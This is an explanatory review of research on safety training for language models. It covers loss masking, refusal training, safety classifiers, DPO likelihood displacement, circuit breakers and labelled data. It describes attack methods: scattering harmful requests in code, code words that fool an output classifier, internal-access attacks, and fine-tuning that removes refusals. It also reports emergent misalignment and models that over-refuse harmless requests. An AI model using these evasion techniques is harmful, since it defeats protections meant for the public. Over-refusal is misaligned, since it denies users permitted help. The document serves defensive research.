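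Yuan, Lin and colleagues provide another reason to doubt that masking neutralises a text. They replaced about 10% of the words in pretraining data with plausible but wrong ones, which made the resulting models worse at predicting clean text. Masking exactly those words undid none of the damage, because the models still learned to use them as context. Adding a signal that marked the same words as unreliable undid about 40% of it. The experiment shows that masked text can still affect what a model writes next, although it tested wrong words rather than harmful ones and measured general prediction rather than safety.

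Most of these language models are small. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a larger one, with 120 billion parameters, and masked a special marker so that the model read the marker but never learned to write it. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the model was markedly safer than an otherwise identical one trained without the mask. According to the paper, the reason is poorly understood.

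Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that a model refuses more selectively if it has learned to write the harmful answers when a special marker is present, which is almost the opposite of this view. Their method assumes that the developer keeps the weights private.

### Refusing partway through an answer

Loss masking can also teach a model to stop once it has started to give a harmful answer. Ordinary refusal training gives no practice at this, because its example answers nearly always refuse in their first few words. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) calls this a refusal position bias. A later version, published in 2025, reports tests of two safety-trained Llama 3 models on 800 attack prompts. The 8-billion-parameter model refused 480 times and the 70-billion-parameter model 443 times, and all but 2 of each model's refusals came within the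 first five tokens. An attack that gets such a model past its first few words will therefore usually succeed.

Their method, decoupled refusal training, uses a harmful request $q$, a safe answer $r$ and a harmful answer $\hat r$. For each example, it minimises

$$-\log p(r \mid q, \hat r_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|\hat r|}\log p(\text{sorry} \mid q, \hat r_{<t}).$$

The first term places a harmful opening of random length $k$ after the request as context and trains the model only to continue with the safe answer. The second term trains the model to say "sorry" at every point in the harmful answer. With the answer "Start with a tension wrench" from the earlier example, it trains the model to say "sorry" straight after the request, then after "Start", after "Start with", and so on.

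Neither term rewards the model for writing a harmful word. The second makes harmful words less likely, because raising the probability of "sorry" after "Start with a tension" lowers the probability of "wrench". It therefore acts partly like a penalty, but it also shifts the lost probability to a safe word.

The researchers used 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary instructions, then tried six kinds of attack and judged the answers by hand. In Llama 3 70B, the average attack success rate was 70.6% after ordinary refusal training and 8.8% after the new method. In a Mistral model made of eight 7-billion-parameter parts, the rate fell from 79.1% to 8.7%. Average helpfulness scores hardly changed in either model.

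The method also reduced average attack success from 34.9% to 2.2% in a version of Llama 3 70B that Meta had already trained for safety, while the average of the three helpfulness scores fell from 89.3 to 87.0. Those scores came from maths problems, exam questions and general instructions, so they are little help in judging whether the model also interrupts harmless answers on sensitive subjects.

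Most of the benefit came from training the model to say "sorry" at every position. The table gives average attack success rates for Llama 3 70B. Some attacks used only prompts, while others exploited access to the model itself, for instance by removing the formatting that marks text as coming from a user.

| Refusal training | Attacks through prompts | Attacks using access to the model |
|---|---|---|
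| Ordinary, same number of requests | 66.1% | 85.3% |
| With harmful openings | 55.8% | 30.5% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| With both | 11.8% | 3.0% |

Training on harmful openings alone did nothing against an attack that hides the request in unfinished computer code, which succeeded 88% of the time. Adding practice at switching to a refusal at every position in the harmful answer cut this to 21.5%. Using the same harmful answers as the rejected half of preference pairs only reduced the average success rate across attacks to 60.9%, so how the answers were used in training mattered more than whether they were included.

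The model doesn't always stop soon enough. On one set of jailbreaks, the new method blocked 79 of the 82 attacks that had beaten ordinary refusal training, but in 41 of those 79 cases the model began a harmful answer before stopping. A few words may not matter much if they are part of an insult or a vague plan, but they could if they name the right reagent.

Tan and colleagues have since used a similar idea in pretraining, pairing unsafe openings with safe continuations. Neither group retrained its models to find out whether reading the harmful text had made them more capable of harm.

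### Giving the harmful examples to a separate classifier

A developer can also leave the main model alone and train a second model to check its conversations, as Anthropic does with its Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason to prefer this. When the researchers tried to train harmful behaviour out of a model using successful red-team attacks, the improvement did not carry over reliably to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

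The constitution is a list of rules in plain language. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model writes requests that cover the rules, then writes harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating these, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also have a model devise new attacks, and they add harmless requests to keep the classifiers from blocking ordinary users.

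One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer as the main model writes it, and estimates after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so that it can cut the answer off. For an answer $t_{1:T}$ with label $y$, which is 1 if the answer is harmful, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(y,t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

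The sum measures the error in the harmfulness estimate at every point in the answer. The researchers include the first term, the ordinary next-token loss with weight $\lambda$, to keep the classifier from fitting its examples too closely. The output classifier therefore does practise writing harmful answers. Users see only its decisions, but the developer needs to guard its weights too.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody had found one that got at least half the detail of an unguarded model on all ten. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to use.

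A later version in the same paper was much more practical. The guarded model blocked over 95% of new jailbreak attempts on chemical weapons questions, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor paper, begins with two ways around this system. An attacker could scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking computer code and have the model reassemble it. The attacker could also tell the model to use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that hadn't read the request. The researchers' solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request.

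This was more robust but took more compute, so they put a check that needs less in front of it. In the final version, that check is a linear probe on the main model's activations. The probe adds almost no compute because the main model has already produced those activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

In the table below, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

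| System | Running cost, with first design at 100 | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

If the rebuilt first design used about as much compute as the original, the final system would add less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

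The improvement in robustness from the probe is much less certain. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, and at the previous system's rate they would have found 1.7. The evidence that exchange classifiers improved on the first design is better, since red-teamers found 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts on the three newer systems combined and 13 in 695,000 on the first design. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with a low-compute classifier in front, using automated tools and considerable effort.

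The probe also complicates the idea that a classifier can be trained on the harmful examples so that the main model doesn't have to be, because the probe relies on the main model already representing the difference between harmful and harmless conversations. If a developer heavily filtered dangerous subjects out of the pretraining data, the probe might lose some finer distinctions, as Rathi and Radford's medical probes did.

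### Other models these methods depend on

Reddit users wrote the toxic text for SLUNG, but models that didn't refuse harmful requests wrote the harmful answers for the other two methods. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to be harmful, and Anthropic used a helpful-only model. Llama 3 70B probably had little new to learn from reading the smaller Llama model's answers.

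To train a frontier model to stop partway through giving expert help with a pathogen, a developer might need expert answers as training data. How much the model learns from masked text would then matter a great deal, and the medical results suggest that it learns something. A separate classifier avoids this risk for the main model, but the developer still has to store the answers and protect the model that wrote them.

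A classifier also protects only the systems that run it. During Anthropic's red-teaming, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. With a downloadable model, the user can leave the classifier out. In the chemical weapons test, that would reduce the share of attacks blocked from over 95% to 14%, even without any retraining.

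Refusals that begin partway through an answer stay in a downloaded model's weights and would make the model harder to jailbreak, but further fine-tuning could probably remove them, as it removes other refusals. Loss masking offers more protection, because fine-tuning would have to teach the model to write material it never learned to write. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that hiding the words from the model completely would slow that teaching more than loss masking does.

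## Whether penalising a harmful answer makes a safe one more likely

Loss masking pushes a model neither towards harmful words nor away from them. With other methods, a developer takes a harmful answer, perhaps one that a red team obtained, and trains the model to make it less likely. This does not necessarily make safe answers more likely, because the lost probability has to go to other answers, and some of those may be harmful too. In one experiment from 2024, a model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell from about three-quarters to a third after training whose sole purpose was to make it refuse.

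### What each method does with the harmful answer

Unlikelihood training acts on single words. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, developed it to stop language models from repeating themselves. For each word $c$ that should not come next, it adds the loss

$$-\log\big(1-p(c \mid x_{<t})\big),$$

which is the same penalty that one version of SLUNG applies to toxic words.

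Suppose a jailbreak has mostly worked, and the model will begin its answer with "Sure" (probability 0.6), "Certainly" (0.3) or "Sorry" (0.1). The developer penalises "Sure". In the units of the earlier examples, this lowers the score of "Sure" by 0.6 and raises the scores of "Certainly" and "Sorry" by 0.45 and 0.15, in proportion to their current probabilities. The probability of "Sure" falls to about 0.36, but "Certainly" rises to 0.51 and "Sorry" only to 0.13. The chance that the model starts to comply falls from 90% to 87%.

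Welleck and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing the penalty with the ordinary loss on the word that should come next. The more likely the unwanted word is, the harder their combined loss pushes towards the right one. A developer can pair the penalty with a refusal in the same way, but only where there is a right next word. Halfway through a harmful answer, the developer has to supply that word, as decoupled refusal training does with "sorry".

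Direct preference optimisation (DPO) compares whole answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. For a request $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

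Here $p_0$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the model should stay to its starting point. In refusal training, $y^+$ is the refusal and $y^-$ is usually the harmful answer. Training gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

For each answer, DPO takes the ratio of its current probability to its probability before training, and the loss depends only on how the two ratios compare. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If training halves the refusal's probability and cuts the harmful answer's to a hundredth of what it was, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.52, even though the model has become less likely to give that refusal. The same can happen with most variants of DPO.

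Circuit breaking works on the model's internal activity and leaves word probabilities out of the loss. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, ran harmful text $x_s$ and ordinary text $x_r$ through both the original model and a copy in training. Writing $r_0$ for the original model's activations and $r$ for the copy's, they minimised

$$c_s\max\big(0,\cos(r(x_s),r_0(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\lVert r(x_r)-r_0(x_r)\rVert.$$

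The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore changes the copy's activations on harmful text until they no longer resemble the original's, and the second keeps its activations on ordinary text the same. During training, the weight $c_s$ starts high and falls by half, while $c_r$ rises from zero to the same final value.

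For a model that already refused well, Zou and colleagues removed the requests from the harmful examples and kept only the answers. They wanted to scramble the model's internal activity behind a harmful answer, but a request might have triggered a refusal instead. They also added refusals to the ordinary text so that training would preserve the model's tendency to refuse.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers 38.1% of the time before this treatment and 3.8% afterwards, averaged over nine kinds of attack and a test with no attack. When an attacker wrote the first words of the answer for the model, the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. A score for general conversation barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10.

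None of this makes a coherent safe answer more likely. A circuit-broken model that starts on a harmful answer may produce gibberish, which is enough to stop a poison recipe but little help to someone who needs to know why two cleaning products are dangerous together. A developer who wants a clear refusal still has to train the model to give one.

### Where the lost probability goes

In theory, DPO should avoid the problem in the "Sure" and "Certainly" example. If the two answers begin with different words, the loss raises the score of the preferred first word, lowers the score of the rejected one by the same amount, and leaves every other score unchanged. If scores could move independently, the preferred first word would always become more likely.

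Training can't adjust each word's score independently, because a language model computes all the scores from the same list of numbers, its hidden state, which represents the text so far. The model multiplies that state by each word's own weights, so changing the state to raise one word's score also changes the scores of all the others. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that this can make the preferred answer less likely even as the training loss falls, an effect they call likelihood displacement.

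A very small model can produce this effect. Suppose someone asks whether the model will help with a burglary, and it can reply "No", "Never" or "Yes". Let the hidden state be a single number $h$, and let each word's score be $h$ times its weight, which is −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". Real training changes the weights as well as $h$, but this example keeps them fixed for simplicity.

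The model starts at $h=-1$, and the developer trains it to prefer "No" to "Never", perhaps because "No" is more polite. The log of the ratio between their probabilities is $-h-(-2h)=h$, so the loss falls whenever $h$ rises.

| Hidden state | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h=-1$ (start) | 27% | 72% | 1% |
| $h=-0.3$ | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| $h=0.5$ | 16% | 10% | 74% |

Early on, the training seems to work, since "No" becomes more likely. By $h=0.5$ the loss has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.62 if $\beta$ is 0.1, and "No" is now more likely than "Never". But the model says "Yes" about three times in four. The loss doesn't stop $h$ from rising further, and at $h=2$ the model would say "Yes" more than 99% of the time.

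"Yes" gains because its weights point in the direction that separates "No" from "Never". Razin and colleagues prove more generally that, for one-word answers, the words that gain most are those whose weights align best with the preferred word's weights minus the rejected word's. When the two words mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction mostly cancels their shared meaning, and the remainder may point in almost any direction.

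The same thing happened in real models. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on one request at a time, with one-word answers. When OLMo learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over the runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When Llama learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the words that became more likely.

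These reversals were often brief. In OLMo, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five training steps, but by step 25 "no" with a leading space, which the model treats as a separate token, had gained 0.90. This displacement is harmless because the answer means the same. The one-word experiments therefore show that probability can move to the opposite meaning, but they are weaker evidence that it stays there.

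Training on many pairs can also cause displacement. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested single updates and found that training on one pair made the preferred answer, and others with a similar meaning, more likely. With many pairs, updates for one request also affected answers to related requests and could make their preferred answers less likely. The single-pair result is consistent with the one-word experiments, because a single update is much less training and displacement depends on how similar the two answers are.

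### When both answers are refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested a setup closer to what a developer would use. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to every unsafe request in a set taken from a test called SORRY-Bench. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or as compliance, and a refusal always ranked above an answer that complied. If both answers were of the same type, a general-purpose reward model ranked them. The researchers then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

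On the training requests, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on new requests fell by similar amounts. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes one case in which Gemma had refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after training.

Both models already had some safety training, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. In those cases, the developer was in effect training the model to prefer one refusal to another, which is the same problem as with "No" and "Never", but with full-length answers. Refusal rates fell when the researchers trained only on these pairs, and also when they trained only on pairs in which both answers complied.

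To find the troublesome pairs, they derived a similarity score from their theory, the centred hidden embedding similarity or CHES. The version they used here corrects for length:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = m^+\!\cdot m^- - m^+\!\cdot m^+,$$

where $m^+$ and $m^-$ are the model's average hidden states over the preferred and rejected answers. If the two averages are identical, the score is 0. If they are at right angles it is negative, so a high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly.

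The original version of the score, which uses sums instead of averages, predicted displacement well on ordinary preference data. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, while in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred answers became more likely. The number of edits separating the two texts, a measure suggested earlier, did not predict displacement.

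In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores made refusal rates rise instead of fall. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates began to drop again. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answers also kept refusal rates from falling, but raised them less than filtering the pairs did.

The filter discarded at least 85% of the dataset, but most of the discarded pairs contained no useful lesson about refusing. It tended to keep pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, and a developer could find many of these by reading the judge's labels. A human-labelled set of pairs, with answers from many different models, caused no displacement even without filtering.

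The result from Razin and colleagues is best read as a warning about the natural shortcut of taking a model that already refuses most things, sampling some answers and training it on whichever ones score higher. They don't claim that DPO usually makes models less safe, and developers have used it successfully for years.

### When the rejected answer is really harmful

In the small example, a developer who prefers "No" to "Yes" gets a much better result. The log ratio is now $-3h$, so training pushes $h$ down. At $h=-2$ the model outputs "No" 12% of the time, "Never" 88% and "Yes" 0.03%. "No" has still lost more than half its probability, but that probability has gone to "Never", which is a firmer refusal.

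Something similar seems to happen in full-sized experiments. Cherednichenko and Klypa (*Suan*, 2026) fine-tuned eight base models of about 7 to 12 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, then trained them to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones from a public dataset. They compared DPO with IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever wider one, and with their own method, Suan. Suan adds a term that grows when the probability of either answer moves away from its starting value. The table shows averages across the eight models. Over-refusal is the share of 1,320 harmless but harmful-looking requests that a model refused. Another model rated answer quality from 1 to 5.

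| Training | Attack success rate (HarmBench) | Over-refusal | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.1 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.8 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.1 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.2 |

DPO made the models much safer, so clear contrast kept the lost probability away from harmful answers. Displacement still occurred in Gemma 2, where the preferred answers became markedly less likely during training. The models as a group also came to refuse almost a third of the harmless requests. When asked how to make a harmless virtual virus for teaching, one model called the idea illegal and then repeated its refusal word for word. As with "Never", the probability may have gone to refusals broader than those in the data.

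A shortage of harmless look-alikes in the training data could also cause over-refusal, but IPO and Suan used the same data and refused far fewer harmless requests, so the choice of loss must account for much of the difference. Suan's lead over the other methods is less certain, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings partly on tests they also used in the comparison, but ran the other methods with their published default settings.

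Penalising a harmful answer can also backfire when the model was already unlikely to give it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* finds that the less likely the rejected output already was, the more strongly penalising it concentrates probability on the most likely alternative. Training towards the preferred answer no longer offsets this effect after the first few words, because the two answers then have different contexts. Suppose that at some point in a harmful answer the rejected word has a probability of 1%, a different harmful word has 60%, and a switch to a refusal has 39%. Lowering the log probability of the rejected word by a full step of the kind used earlier reduces its probability to 0.2%, but the other harmful word rises to 65% and the refusal falls to 34%.

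Unlikelihood training would barely change the probability of a word that the model already gives only a 1% chance. DPO reduces the weight of a whole pair of answers once the model ranks them correctly, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, which studies models that handle images and text, argues that this reduction is often too weak for easy rejected answers. A cartoonishly evil answer that the model would never have written may therefore be a poor choice of rejected answer, even though it contrasts sharply with a refusal.

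Several proposed fixes limit the push against the rejected answer. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, found that rejected answers dominate the loss and bounded their influence. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push so that the preferred answer continues to guide training. It also describes DPO-Positive, an older variant that keeps the preferred answer's probability from falling. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also traces the problem to updates against rejected answers, but changes the training procedure rather than the loss.

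These fixes mostly protect the preferred answer, which is sensible, but a model could keep its probability for one particular refusal and still shift the remaining probability from one harmful answer to another. Safety depends on the total probability of all harmful answers, which developers can only estimate by sampling from the model and checking the outputs. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still described displacement as a critical issue for methods of this type.

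### Whether the penalised material can come back

Training can make an answer unlikely and still leave the model able to write it. Lee, Bai and colleagues showed this with GPT-2 by getting it to produce toxic text again after DPO had made such text less likely.

Circuit breaking disrupts the activity behind harmful answers, so in principle it should do better. But in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) strengthened a type of attack that requires access to the model's internals and got harmful answers from circuit-broken models in every test case. Zou and colleagues had included a weaker attack of this type in their own tests and called it unrealistically strong. Such attacks are unrealistic against a model that a company runs on its own servers, but anyone can attempt them on a model they have downloaded. In *Deep Ignorance*, even retraining on Wikipedia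 text undid circuit breaking.

There is less evidence on whether penalised answers could still be recovered from a current frontier model, but nothing in these losses would obviously erase them.

### Whose answers to use

If the ability to write harmful answers survives training, a developer should at least avoid adding to it. This is one reason to take rejected answers from the model itself, since they are unlikely to contain facts the model lacks. An expert's answer might contain such facts, and training exposes the model to them even though the loss makes the answer less likely.

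Rafailov and colleagues recommended sampling both answers from the starting model for a different reason. The loss measures changes from that model. For pairs from elsewhere, they suggested first fine-tuning the starting model on the preferred answers to bring it closer to the source of the data.

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much the source of answers used in training matters for safety. They fine-tuned six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on a mix of general and safety data, then used DPO on answers to 10,000 safety-related requests, varying only the source of the answers. The table shows how often the resulting models gave fully harmful answers in a jailbreaking test, averaged over the six.

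| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | 14% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22% |
| Public dataset, as people labelled it | Same dataset | 26% |
| Best from a pool of 6 similar models | Worst from the same pool | 28% |
| GPT-4o | The model's own | 54% |
| A larger model | The model's own | 55% |
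| Preferred answer from the public dataset | The model's own | 57% |

A reward model chose the best and worst answers in the first, second and fourth rows. Similar choices of source made almost no difference on five multiple-choice tests of general ability.

The bottom three rows show far worse results, and text from outside the model can't fully explain them. The pairs from the public dataset contain no text from the model, yet they did about twice as well as pairs that set the same preferred answers against the model's own. The problem seems to be that the two answers in a pair came from different writers. Training on GPT-4o's answers drove the loss close to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to distinguish the writers' styles but learned little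 about safety.

They could not identify the style features responsible. With preferred answers from the dataset, the attack success rate in one model was 51%. The rate was 49% when they matched the average lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, 60% when they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they matched how relevant the answers were.

At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. In the bottom three rows, the researchers marked the model's own answer as rejected whatever it contained. These models already had some safety training, so some of those answers were presumably sound refusals, and DPO would then have made those refusals less likely. In the rows where a reward model chose both answers, a good refusal from the model could be marked as preferred. A useful comparison would keep the different writers but use only pairs whose rejected answer is harmful.

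*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a cleaner test of the preferred side, from the training of a small commercial-style language model. The model's developers tried refusals written by people and refusals the model wrote itself when a system prompt told it to refuse. When they set the human refusals against the model's normal answers, the model began to refuse too much and forgot other things it had learned. Training on its own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without those side effects. The developers think this happened because the model was very unlikely to write the human refusals itself, so training had to change it a lot to make them likely. This agrees with the evidence on reasoning models, where refusals in an unfamiliar style did more damage than refusals in the model's own style.

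Razin and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, but the difference may come from how the pairs were built. Razin and colleagues saw a large drop in refusals when they used the model's own answers, but not when they used pairs from many other models. However, most of their pairs contained two refusals. Wang and colleagues had a reward model pick the best and worst of several answers, which would usually leave a wider difference in safety. They also found that the safest models came from pairs that a simple classifier could separate moderately well. Pairs that were nearly impossible or trivial to separate produced less safe models.

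The two studies are compatible if the two answers in a good pair come from the same writer and really differ in whether they help with harm. That is my reading of why the results differ, and neither group tested it directly.

Pairs of this kind get harder to collect as a model gets safer, because it seldom writes a harmful answer on request. Successful red-team attacks are an obvious source. They record harmful answers that the model wrote, and the developer can pair each one with a refusal from the same model. Because the model gave the rejected answer, at least under attack, that answer is less likely to be too easy. Anthropic's researchers found that training on successful attacks did not carry over reliably to new settings, so even well-matched pairs may teach a model to resist only the attacks that produced them.

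## Whether labelling harmful examples stops a model learning them

A developer could also leave a harmful answer in the training data and attach a warning to it, as security teachers do when they show students a flawed program marked "do not use". In one small experiment with language models, a warning made almost no difference, while in others labels greatly reduced how much harmful text models wrote. The studies differ mainly in who controls the label once the model is in use. In both kinds of study, the models seem to have learned the labelled material.

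### A warning that the model copies

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on different versions of a dataset. One version presented code with security flaws as correct, and another wrapped it in warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE". Other versions described the flaws in prose, mentioned them in passing in stories and news, or contained only secure code. Each version also included ordinary clean code. The model then answered new requests for code such as database queries and login systems.

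| Fine-tuning data | Outputs with insecure code |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Insecure code, no warning | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% |
| Prose about the flaws | 33.3% |
| Passing mentions | 23.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The paper doesn't give the number of outputs, but all six rates are multiples of 1/30, which suggests 30 outputs for each version. If so, the model trained with warnings wrote insecure code 23 times, and the model trained without them did so 25 times. A gap that small could occur if the warnings had no effect, but also if they lowered the true rate by 20 percentage points. The rise from 5 insecure outputs before training to 23 after training with warnings is much too large to be chance, but the rise from 5 to 10 after training on prose could easily be chance.

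Every output from the model trained on warnings contained the warning text, including at least seven with no insecure code beneath it. The model had apparently learned the warning and the code as a single pattern. For a request $x$, a warning $w$ and insecure code $y$, the probability of writing both is

$$p(w,y \mid x) = p(w \mid x)\,p(y \mid w,x).$$

Fine-tuning on these examples raises both factors, because the warning is part of the text the model learns to write. Afterwards, the probability of writing the warning, $p(w \mid x)$, was close to 1, and the probability of writing insecure code after the warning, $p(y \mid w,x)$, was about 0.77. Blocking the model from writing the warning would have been a useful test of whether the insecure code disappeared as well.

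Enkhbayar also examined Gemma-2-2B, another small model, and found an internal feature that was very active on insecure code, with or without a warning, and nearly inactive on secure code. Enkhbayar concludes that models fail to separate describing a flaw from implementing it. But the insecure code is of the same kind with or without the warning, so even a model that understood the warning would probably show much of the same activity in both cases.

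This is one author's work on small models and one kind of harm, and some of the results are hard to reconcile. For example, in a test of system prompts, telling the model that security didn't matter raised the rate of insecure code from 7% to 20%, but 7% is lower than any rate in the table.

### Labels that the developer controls

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, had much more success with labels on toxic text. They used an automatic tool to score passages for toxicity from 0 to 1, then labelled most of those scoring 0.5 or more and many of those below 0.1. Their MEDA method adds the score, such as "toxicity: 0.5", while INST adds a sentence, such as "This is a toxic post". About 4% of the passages were toxic, and they left a tenth of those unlabelled so the models would also see toxic text in its usual form.

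They pretrained models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, had each write 25 continuations for each of about 100,000 openings, and measured how often at least one of the 25 was toxic. With INST's "non-toxic" label in front of the opening, this probability was 0.14, which is 61% lower than for ordinary models. Without the label in the prompt, it was only about 7% lower. Replacing the toxic training passages with harmless ones lowered it by 17%. So the models trained with labels had learned to write toxic text, and to avoid it when the prompt included the "non-toxic" label.

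*Safety Pretraining* marked potentially unsafe content with a single special token, inserted at random at 5% of the positions in harmful passages and never in safe ones. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well. The model learns to predict this tag like any other token, so it gives the tag a higher probability in harmful text. That probability then works as a running estimate of harm.

Safe Beam Search uses this estimate while the model writes. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers at once, extends each with likely next words, and keeps the most probable results. The safe version first checks how likely the tag is to come next after each candidate, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. Suppose someone asks about the neighbour's lock, and the four candidates, with the tag's probability after each, are "Start with a" (6%), "Start by" (4%), "I can't" (0.1%) and "Breaking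 into" (1%). The search discards both answers beginning with "Start", however probable they were. Because it always discards half, some candidates survive even if all of them are harmful.

After fine-tuning on harmless maths data, the attack success rate was about 8% for a model with tags in pretraining and about 30% for one with tags only in fine-tuning. The paper treats this as evidence that tagging has to start early. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of early tagging, because the model with late tags had standard pretraining and so apparently also lacked the rewritten pages and refusals, which help even without tags. Late tags lowered the rate by about 9 points from the matching untagged model's 38.8%, and early tags lowered it by about 12 points from 20.0%. Early tags still did better in proportion, removing more than half of the remaining harmful answers, compared with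 about a quarter for late tags.

The benefit also depends on how the developer generates text. Sam and colleagues attacked their models with GCG and found that starting the safety material partway through pretraining made the models much more robust with Safe Beam Search, but the timing made no noticeable difference with ordinary sampling. With Safe Beam Search, the models also refused slightly more harmless requests when the tags had been present from early in pretraining.

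Unlike loss masking, these methods train the model on harmful text in the same way as any other text. A label can therefore control when a behaviour appears without preventing the model from learning it. With INST, the developer chooses the heading, and with Safe Beam Search, the developer steers the model away from text it associates with the tag. Enkhbayar's warnings gave the developer no such control, because the model wrote them itself and nothing stopped it from going on to write the code. Anyone who downloads a model can also leave out the label or the special search.

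### How far harmful training spreads

Labels may be more useful for limiting the side effects of harmful training. Fine-tuning on one kind of harmful answer can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They asked the model open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. In some answers it praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, although its training data contained nothing of the kind. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, and 65% when the questions contained cues from the coding task.

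OpenAI found the same effect after training models on wrong answers in any one of many narrow fields, but not after training them on correct answers. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect information or vulnerable code, and it was strongest in a helpful-only version.

This gives a developer with a large collection of harmful answers another reason not to train a model to imitate them. Even if the answers contain no new facts, training on them may change how the model behaves elsewhere.

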